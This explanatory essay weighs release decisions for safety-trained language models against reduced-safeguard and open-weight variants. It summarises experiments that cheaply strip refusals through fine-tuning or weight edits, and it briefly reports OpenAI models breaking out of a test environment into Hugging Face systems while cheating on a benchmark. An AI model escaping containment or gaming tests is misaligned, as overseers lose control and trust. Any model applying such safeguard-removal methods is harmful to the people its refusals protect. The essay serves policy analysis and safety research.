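# Release decisions for safety-trained language models and for variants with reduced safeguards

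## Safety-trained models, reduced-safeguard variants and open weights

A large language model is a program that produces text or computer code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the part of a model that captures what it has learned.

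Developers usually build a safety-trained language model in two stages. They first pretrain it on a huge and varied body of text, then train it further to be an assistant that follows instructions. This second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer can therefore produce two versions of one model that are nearly identical except that one refuses to help with a cyberattack and the other helps. A release decision determines who gets which version and in what form.

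### What safety training changes

xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives a short account of how one company trains refusal. It starts with fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The data here are worked examples in which the model reasons about the refusal policy. Reinforcement learning follows: the model answers many requests, and training strengthens whatever produced the better answers. xAI mixes harmful requests with harmless ones at this point, to sharpen the boundary between them. It wants the model to refuse when someone clearly intends to break the law, and to go on answering questions that are merely sensitive or controversial.

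A safety-trained model can also refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's 2025 paper on "safe completions" describes training GPT-5 to answer harmless requests in full and to give only the harmless part of an answer when a question is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful applications. OpenAI reserves outright refusal for requests that no safe answer could satisfy. A copy of such a model without safety training would therefore answer the requests that the original refuses and include the details that the original leaves out.

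None of this removes much knowledge from the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. A model that declines to explain an attack on a computer network may well still contain the information needed to do so. A result published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is consistent with this. Without safeguards, its Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than the previous version on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. It performed about as well as the previous version with safeguards on, so testing only the safeguarded model would have missed the improvement.

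It is risky to assume that a safety-trained model has exactly the same abilities as its unrestricted counterpart. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports experiments in which models were trained to refuse both when they lacked the knowledge to answer and when a request was unsafe. Models that had the safety training first refused unsafe requests at a high rate but lost a substantial amount of general ability and factual accuracy, while models that had it second kept both. These were purpose-built research models, so the results don't show how much ability any commercial model has lost.

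### Safeguards outside the model

Safety training is stored in the weights. Other safeguards sit around the model, on computers that the developer runs.

The most direct safeguard is a filter, often called a classifier, which is a separate system that checks requests or answers and steps in when it detects likely misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead, whether or not Fable 5 would have refused, and the user is told about the switch.

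Monitoring works more slowly, but it can detect misuse that an attacker has split into many harmless-looking requests. After disrupting an espionage campaign that used its models, Anthropic said it had expanded its detection and built better classifiers to flag malicious activity. A developer can close the account of a user it catches misusing a model, or require proof of identity before opening an account.

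Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons: real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, payments to outsiders who find vulnerabilities, threat intelligence, rapid response when someone discovers a new way around the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights. The other safeguards depend on weight security, because a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without classifiers or an account that Anthropic could close.

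All these measures sometimes fail. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports that cleverly worded prompts get forbidden answers out of popular chatbots, and that people have used guarded chatbots to plan mass violence. The outside layers give a developer a chance to notice such a failure and respond.

### What publishing the weights changes

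A closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. "Open-source" is a looser and often misleading label. Özcan and colleagues point out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch. The weights are what matter for misuse, because they are all a person needs to run the model and change it.

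When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses the safeguards that sit outside the model. It can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues say users can trivially disable it. The developer also can't monitor traffic, because the model runs on the user's own machine. Licence terms can forbid particular uses but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

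When a model's weights are released, its safety training is released with them. But anyone who has the weights can tamper with the model, changing its parameters or internal workings so that its safeguards fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that a growing body of experiments finds such tampering cheap.

A developer can withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, which could not be rolled back this way. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Claude Mythos 5, three days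 after releasing them, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. If the weights had been public, a suspension would have stopped new downloads from Anthropic's own site but left every existing copy running. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a safer version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, described the benefits and drawbacks of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper begins with the benefits. People can host an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the provider, adapt it to their own task, and pay only for the computing. They can build on it without worrying that the provider will alter or retire it. Some safety research also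 needs the weights, including part of AISI's own.

On the other side, AISI writes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Its reasoning follows from the losses described above. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access. Refusal training does not, but it is often easy to reverse. A developer that publishes weights so that a hospital can have a model nobody can switch off also makes that model available to criminals.

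How much this matters depends on how capable the public models are. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was mostly six to ten months. AISI tested no other field, so the figure may not hold for biology or other areas. In August 2026 Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the Chinese company Z.ai said its open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for the restricted Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind on turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models an area of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

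### Four kinds of variant

A reduced-safeguard variant is any version of a model that refuses fewer requests than the generally released version. The term is deliberately broad and covers variants with very different makers and users.

Some variants with reduced safeguards are never released. Developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses. Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused the tasks, while the helpful-only version remained well below the skill level needed for an autonomous campaign.

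Developers release other variants through vetted access, meaning only to outside users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Claude Mythos 5, for example, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic planned a separate arrangement for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

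An uncensored model is a publicly shared reduced-safeguard variant of an open-weight model, usually made by a third party with no tie to the original developer. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 uncensored models whose refusals had been removed using one method, according to Michigan Public. Generally, nobody checks who downloads them or why.

The last kind is the harmful-purpose model, which someone has trained or marketed for a harmful task such as writing malware or making sexual images of real people without their consent. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

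It can be hard to tell an uncensored model from a harmful-purpose one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes an uploader who had posted altered copies of one open-weight model. Hugging Face took down the copy with "offensive cyber" in its name in early October 2026. Another copy, advertised only as having had its refusals removed, stayed available to anyone who accepted some conditions, and its maker claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker rightly observes that removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for attacks. A hostile name also does not prove that a model is any better at attacking than a copy with a neutral name. The definition of a harmful-purpose model covers both models trained for a harmful task and models marketed for one, although only the training can add ability.

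### The asymmetry claim

Much of the case for treating guarded and unguarded versions differently rests on the empirical claim that removing safeguards adds a little benefit for some users and much more risk. Suppose that the safety-trained model brings a benefit B and a risk R, measured in a common unit, and that the reduced-safeguard variant brings B + b and R + r. The claim is that r is much larger than b. If so, releasing the variant is always worse than releasing the safety-trained model. It is also worse than releasing nothing whenever r − b is greater than B − R, which can happen even when the safety-trained model is well worth releasing.

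There is some support for a small b. Anthropic found in early data that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to the older model, and that in those sessions the public model performed effectively as well as the restricted one. But the few remaining sessions may hold a good deal of the value. Anthropic set its classifiers cautiously, accepting that they would catch harmless requests, and most biology and chemistry questions went to the older model. A biologist could therefore lose a lot even if the average loss per session was small. Michigan Public's interviewees named others with reason to want fewer refusals, including cybersecurity researchers and police who simulate possible terrorist attacks.

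The size of r is harder to estimate. It depends on how many people would misuse the variant, how much harm they could do with it, and how much of that harm they could have done anyway with a search engine or another model. The marginal risk of the release is the harm they could not have done otherwise. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that language models are much like search engines, and objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Someone who agrees will put r low and b high, and will see no asymmetry.

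The sums also depend on the developer controlling which version people get, which it largely does with a closed model. With an open-weight model, anyone who wants the unguarded version can download the guarded one and remove its safeguards, or find a copy that somebody else has already altered. Releasing the safety-trained model therefore already brings part of r and part of b. A ready-made variant adds to these by sparing people the effort, skill and time needed to remove the safeguards themselves. Is that enough to keep the asymmetry true once the weights are public?

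## Arguments about whether release decisions should differ

People who disagree about release decisions mostly agree about how open weights work, but they differ on what to compare a release with. Some compare open weights with a hosted service that keeps its safeguards. Others assume the safeguards will disappear and ask whether the model is safe enough without them. A third group considers only what the release adds to the models people can already download. Simple arithmetic shows how much the results of these comparisons can differ.

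### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's new model would bring a benefit of 100 and, without safeguards, harm of 60 in the same unit. If the developer hosts the model and the safeguards block 90% of the harm, 6 units of harm remain.

Suppose the developer publishes the weights instead. The misusers who know how to remove the safeguards, who account for 80% of the potential harm, cause their full 48. The safeguards still block 90% of the 12 that the other misusers would have caused, leaving 1.2. The total is 49.2.

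Then somebody posts an uncensored copy. People who could not remove the safeguards themselves no longer need to, so harm rises by at most 10.8, which would bring it back to 60. It would rise by less if some of these people never found the copy or had no computer that could run it.

| What people can get | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with safeguards | 6 | 94 |
| Hosted model without safeguards | 60 | 40 |
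| Open weights, as the developer trained them | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Open weights plus a ready-made uncensored copy | up to 60 | at least 40 |

For simplicity, the table keeps the benefit at 100 in every row, which leaves out any special value of open weights and the legitimate requests that safeguards block. It still gives some evidence that the asymmetry survives publication, though much reduced. Dropping the safeguards adds 54 to the harm on a hosted service, but at most 10.8, a fifth as much, once the weights are public.

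The result depends mostly on the 80% figure. If *s* is the share of potential harm that comes from people who can remove the safeguards, the harm from open weights is 6 + 54*s*. It ranges from 6, the same as for the hosted service, when nobody can remove the safeguards, to 60, the same as with no safeguards, when every misuser can.

### Matching access to safeguards

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release models more openly the safer they are shown to be. Most models could stay open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank checks who gets its medical data. Other people could run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives them no access to the weights. Anthropic already does something similar with hosted models. The Next Web reports that, through Project Glasswing, organisations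 the company has checked can use its hacking-capable models early to look for flaws and repair them, while the company keeps the weights.

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had ever advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants the law to require safety tests of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

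Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's international chief, was blunter than Amodei, telling Bloomberg TV that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). Amodei had written only that they "do potentially present a higher risk" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*). Princen's claim could be true and still be of little use to a developer. A model that would do harm of 2 with no safeguards at all is slightly riskier with open weights, but hardly anyone would think that a reason to withhold them.

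In the invented example, hosting the model beats publishing its weights by 43.2. The case for matching access to safeguards depends on that gap, which is calculated on the assumption that openness has no benefit of its own. Critics reject this assumption. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list several benefits: more people get a say in what a model may do, researchers can run studies that need the weights, outsiders can scrutinise the model, and small companies can build on it and compete. If these benefits add up to more than 43.2, the developer should publish. Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate their total value, and they note that some of the research also needs the training data, which developers of open models often don't release.

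The more serious objection is about who controls access to models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and would concentrate power in unsustainable ways. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. One critic quoted by The Next Web says Anthropic is reluctant because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the seller to set the threshold for release.

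Restricting access to a model also shuts out defenders. In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter supporting open weights and arguing that relying solely on closed models "is not inherently safe" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia, a signatory, added that defenders respond more slowly when they can't inspect advanced AI, adapt it and run it on their own machines (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident supports the letter's narrow claim about closed models, but it provides little evidence about vetted access, because no user was misusing the models and nobody had published their weights.

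Amodei replies that broad access could just as easily favour attackers over defenders. His main worry is biology, where a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wants testing before release to settle such questions. His reply is strong for biology but weaker for software, where a model that finds a flaw can often help fix it.

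It also mostly fails to address the complaint about power. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the danger thresholds and test methods, which would at least take the decision away from the companies. But they concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then have no access to those models, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who shares Howard's fears.

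### Judging open weights as if the safeguards were gone

A developer is mistaken to rely on a model's safeguards if someone is bound to remove them. Casper and colleagues explain that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make removal too much trouble. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, studied open weights at the White House's request. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), points out that whoever removes the safeguards can then freely distribute the result. One successful removal may therefore be enough to make a version without safeguards widely available.

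Users can also remove safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often did not detect this.

American policy briefly adopted this way of judging models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined a class of potentially dangerous models by what they could do or what someone could easily modify them to do. As NTIA explains, a model met the definition even if its developer included safeguards against the dangerous uses. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The idea has lasted longer in testing. For example, OpenAI trained its own open-weight model to misbehave before deciding whether to release it.

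In the example, this approach sets *s* at 1 and the harm at 60, a little above the true figure of 49.2. But if people who can remove the safeguards accounted for only 30% of the potential harm, open weights would cause harm of 22.2, and an estimate of 60 would be almost three times the true figure. If the model's benefit were 50, a developer using that estimate would withhold a model worth publishing.

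The best objection to treating the two kinds of release alike is that the effort of removing safeguards deters some misuse, since many people who would misuse a model are impatient or unskilled. Kapoor and colleagues note that a lack of expertise or computing power may stop people from using open weights even when anyone can download them. Also, a developer that gets no credit for safeguards on an open-weight model has little reason to pay for any.

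The reply to the first point is that the difficulty of removing safeguards protects people only until somebody posts a copy with them already removed. An unskilled user then needs only to find and run a file, and *s* moves towards 1. Thousands of uncensored models are already online, so a developer that expects its model to be popular should expect somebody to post such a copy. A better solution to the incentive problem than ignoring the risk is for testers to attack the safeguards with a realistic amount of money and skill, then judge the resulting model. The developer then gets credit for any safeguard that survives. This test is stricter than judging the model as released, but slightly more lenient than assuming that every safeguard will fail.

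Closed models should be assessed the same way. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer, since people also get around the safeguards on hosted models. If the safeguards in the example blocked 50% of harm instead of 90%, the hosted model would cause harm of 30 and the open one 54, so the advantage of hosting would fall from 43.2 to 24.

### What irreversibility adds

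Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, but that alone doesn't determine whether a developer should publish them. A developer that was certain the model's benefits would outweigh its harms would never want to recall the weights.

Irreversibility matters when the developer is unsure how much harm a model would do. Suppose the figure of 60 in the example is an average of two possibilities, a 75% chance that the unguarded model would do harm of 20 and a 25% chance that it would do harm of 180. With open weights, the safeguards still stop 18% of the harm, so release has a net benefit of 83.6 in the good case and a net harm of 47.6 in the bad one. The average is still a net benefit of 50.8, which appears to favor release. If the developer could withdraw the model, it would do so on discovering that it was in the bad case, and its average net benefit would be 62.7, ignoring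 any harm done before withdrawal. Being unable to withdraw the model therefore lowers the average net benefit by 11.9.

That disadvantage is large when a model can do something new and nobody knows how people will use it. It is close to zero for a model weaker than several that have been public for a year. It is also a reason for the developer to host the model first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if the results are good. Casper and colleagues list this kind of staged release among the technical problems that need more research.

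Withholding a model can also do harm, and some of that harm may be hard to reverse. NTIA warned in its *Recommendations* that prohibiting the release of weights would limit the evidence-gathering needed to judge them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that giving unrestricted models only to the powerful "will lock in power structures forever". That is a political forecast, and it is less certain than the fact that copies of a released model will persist. A company that is holding a model back can also still publish it next year. The irreversibility of release is therefore a good reason to delay, but a much less convincing reason never to publish.

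### Counting only what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant reference point. A language model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment of misuse risk from open models into six steps. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of that harm happens without open models and what defences already exist. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models increase the harm, consider how easily society could build new defences, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.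 They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open one. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had fine-tuned open models to depict particular individuals, and once such a model was available, someone with no expertise could use it on an ordinary laptop. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying general image models, but they called a crackdown on models tailored for the purpose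 "feasible and warranted". Their reasoning therefore supports treating a harmful-purpose model more strictly than a general-purpose one.

These verdicts date from February 2024, and the one on software flaws is much less convincing now. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, but open-weight models have since become very good at finding flaws. Anyone who wants to rely on the method now has to repeat its steps.

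NTIA used a similar test. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology (including smaller models), and from weights that were already public. It applied the same conditions to benefits. In 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It thought the government should consider stepping in once a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits.

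In the invented example, the marginal harm of the release depends on the baseline, which is the harm that existing models already cause. Say an equally capable model is already public, someone has removed its safeguards, and it causes harm of 45. If misusers would switch from that model to the new one, the release raises total harm from 45 to 49.2, a marginal harm of 4.2. If the existing model were weaker and caused harm of only 10, the same release would add 39.2. A developer arguing for release therefore has a strong incentive to choose a high baseline.

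The developer should compare the added harm of 4.2 with the benefit the release adds, not with the full benefit of 100, because an equally capable public model already provides most of that benefit. If the public model provides 97 of the 100, the new release adds a benefit of 3 and harm of 4.2, and the developer should leave it unpublished. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't include a way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks.

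### Refusals as a cost

Some defenders of uncensored models go further and object to the refusals themselves. Eric Hartford, who makes such models, gives four reasons in *Uncensored Models*, an influential defence of them published in 2023. He argues that no single set of values suits everyone, and he doesn't see why OpenAI's should be the default. Refusals also block legitimate work, such as writing a novel whose characters commit murder. He thinks a program on his own computer should do what he tells it, as his toaster does. Finally, he argues that a developer who wants to build in different values needs to start from a model without the original ones.

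The argument about legitimate work is the best of these, and people can check it by measuring what refusals block. The toaster argument holds only for harmless objects, because societies restrict many things people own that can badly hurt others. Hartford also concedes more than his title suggests. He thinks it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. He would therefore accept the guarded version as the default for the public, but he disagrees with Anthropic over whether anyone should need permission to use the version with reduced safeguards.

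Weidmann, who likens language models to search engines, told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". On this view, removing refusals makes a model answer requests it would have refused, but gives it no new knowledge. Weidmann also complains that a few companies decide what is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues make a milder form of this complaint. They think that a closed model imposes one developer's view of acceptable behaviour on everybody, but they don't conclude that developers should drop refusals.

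Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and published the response, including its objection that he failed to acknowledge the inherent risk of misuse. He thought both sides had some validity but judged his own argument stronger. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some uncensored models have a "bubbly persona" and congratulate users on the idea of building a bomb. He worries about how that encouragement might affect someone with no other social contact. If Hunter is right, an uncensored model can encourage users as well as answer their questions, which a search engine doesn't do. But this is one expert's impression from watching the models, and it doesn't show how often encouragement leads to violence.

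The example shows why release is more contested for open weights. On the hosted service, safeguards prevent harm of 54, so they are worth having unless they block more than 54 of benefit. On open weights, they prevent only 10.8. The case for publishing an uncensored copy therefore requires only that it bring legitimate users more than 10.8 of extra benefit. But skilled legitimate users can remove the refusals as easily as skilled criminals can, so a ready-made copy benefits only people who lack that skill.

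### When every release adds a little

Judging releases by marginal risk has a weakness when many developers do it in turn. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds less than 5 units to the harm already happening. A public model already causes 45 units, and a developer's new model would add 4.2, so it passes. The next developer measures from 49.2, adds another 4.2 and also passes. After ten such releases, total harm has reached 87 units, even though every developer followed the rule.

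Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a similar concern in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* about OpenAI's decision to publish its gpt-oss models. OpenAI had concluded that the danger was not "substantially" greater than from existing models. Özcan and colleagues call that standard a moving target, set inside the company without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. NTIA likewise warned that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute one more, even though its own third condition measures each risk against the weights already in circulation.

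A developer deciding alone can correctly argue that withholding the tenth model would prevent harm of 4.2 and change nothing else. That comparison is wrong for a rule that binds every developer, because the rule can change what all ten do. Anyone writing such a rule should compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world without them.

One remedy is to measure added harm from a fixed date. If the rule capped total added harm at 20, the first four releases would pass, with a total of 16.8, and the fifth would fail. The fifth developer could fairly object, since its model is no worse than the others. The limit would also do little if developers in other countries ignored it, and NTIA accepts that restrictions on weights depend heavily on international agreement. A growing total of harm can also be worth accepting. If each of the ten releases added 10 in benefit, the total benefit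 would be 100 and the total harm 42, so stopping them would be a loss.

Forecasts make the baseline even harder to define. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as with the present one. A developer could therefore argue that a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, so its own release adds only six months of harm. If the rival reasons the same way, both publish, and each can cite the other's expected release as justification.

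Timing is also a problem because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA therefore expected that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. It suggested monitoring closed models, which usually reach a dangerous capability first. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway" and advised that restrictions work best if governments act within that period. AISI's latest measurements put it at four to seven months for cybersecurity.

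## Experiments on removing safeguards from open weights

In the invented example, the harm from open weights depended mostly on *s*, the share of potential harm that comes from people who can remove the safeguards. Nobody has measured *s*, but researchers have measured a related quantity, the money, time and computing needed to remove the safeguards from a published model. Very little is needed for small and medium-sized models, while the evidence for the largest ones is thinner and more mixed.

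### From $200 to a few minutes

Meta put a lot of work into the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight models from 2023 whose largest member has 70 billion parameters. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid most of that training by fine-tuning the largest model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They used one GPU and spent less than $200. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned model refused five (0.6%). The refusal rate rose to 1.9% when they added copyright requests, which their training examples did not cover.

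Tampering also worked much better than prompting alone. On a different set of requests, the original models still refused 35% to 55% of the time when given a simple prompting trick, while the altered 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models refused none with the same trick.

By 2024, removing safety training took very little computing power. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed it from Meta's next generation of models with standard fine-tuning methods. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and less than $0.50, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes. Volkov also altered the smaller model in half an hour on a free cloud service. The change fits in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model without repeating the fine-tuning.

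These figures cover different things, so they don't show that the price fell eightyfold in a year. The $200 paid for making the training examples as well as renting the GPU, while the $2.50 paid only for the GPU, since Volkov reused examples from earlier projects, including the one by Lermen and colleagues. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model in about ten minutes, but they noted in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that creating good examples "requires non-trivial effort". Someone with no examples to reuse in 2024 would have needed more than $2.50, mostly in the form of work.

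WYSU (2026), another NPR station, reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but became much more accessible in the months before May 2026. This is compatible with Volkov's one-minute result, because Volkov already knew what to do and better tools have mainly reduced the skill required.

Altered copies also seem to be appearing sooner after release. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B and the first high-quality public version without refusals. The toolmaker Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Weidmann has an interest in reporting a fast time, and removing safeguards quickly doesn't necessarily mean removing them well. Still, a developer that expects its safeguards to last several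 weeks should probably plan for less than a day.

### Why removal is cheap

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights, so someone who wants the answers only has to train away the refusals. Fine-tuning can therefore be orders of magnitude cheaper than building a model, as Lermen and colleagues point out, and Meta has already paid to build the models it releases.

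Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in the long list of numbers that makes up a model's internal activity as it processes a request. This direction works roughly like a warning signal, strong when a request looks harmful and weak otherwise. Their method edits the weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer produce the signal. Most of what the model uses to write code or answer exam questions lies outside this direction, so in principle the edit doesn't affect it.

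*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) cites later findings that refusal involves several directions rather than one, and reports that refusal is spread widely through the layers of very large models. It also cites a theory that current safety training is "shallow" and mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If that is right, little stops a model from continuing once it has begun to comply.

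Both accounts fit how little data it takes to remove safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples pushed a 2-billion-parameter model's refusal rate below 30%. Refusals fell similarly in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Ten examples are too few to teach a model organic chemistry, but they can be enough to train it to answer requests it used to refuse.

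### What TamperBench found

Until recently, these results were hard to compare because each team chose its own models, methods and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five had extra defences. Some of the tampering was malicious, and some imitated a customer who accidentally damages a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

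For each combination of model and tampering method, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an altered model only if its score on a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning had fallen by no more than 10%, a condition many earlier studies lacked.

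All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Those models averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across all the malicious methods, so an attacker would not have needed to pick the best one. But each figure is the best of 40 trials, and an attacker's first attempt would often do worse.

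The scores after tampering are also hard to interpret without the scores before it. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after. Its safety training had not been preventing much, so removing it made little difference. Tampering adds the most harm when developers tried hardest to make the model safe.

Hossain and colleagues ran some early tests of whether these results hold for larger models. Under one kind of malicious fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86, against 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller version. Two larger models are a small sample, but the results give no sign that size protects a model.

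### A trillion parameters

The best open-weight models are now far larger than any in TamperBench. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security firm Cracken AI wanted a version of Kimi K2 that would help with authorised attacks on clients' systems but still refuse other harmful requests, so they edited its weights to suppress refusals about cybersecurity specifically.

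On the firm's own test, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%. The altered model still refused every request for explicit content and 75% of those about violence, but its refusals of requests that would violate someone's privacy fell to 44%. On requests compiled from established public tests, its cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%, which suggests that more than half of them survived. Hadetskyi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests partly to how clearly each one separates cybersecurity from related subjects. The gap is a good reason to distrust any removal figure from a single test, especially one designed by the people who removed the safeguards.

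The 51% should not reassure Moonshot much, though, because Hadetskyi and colleagues were trying to keep some refusals. They report that publicly available uncensored versions of Kimi K2 refuse 0% to 20% of requests in every category.

They also applied one fixed procedure to 24 models, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to one trillion (Kimi K2). Some models lost their refusals in every category, while two large ones, Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, kept all of theirs. On average, refusals of cybercrime requests fell by 15.5 percentage points, far less than the near-total removal that Lermen and colleagues achieved. A model's size did not predict how easily it lost its refusals. Its architecture and type of safety training were better predictors.

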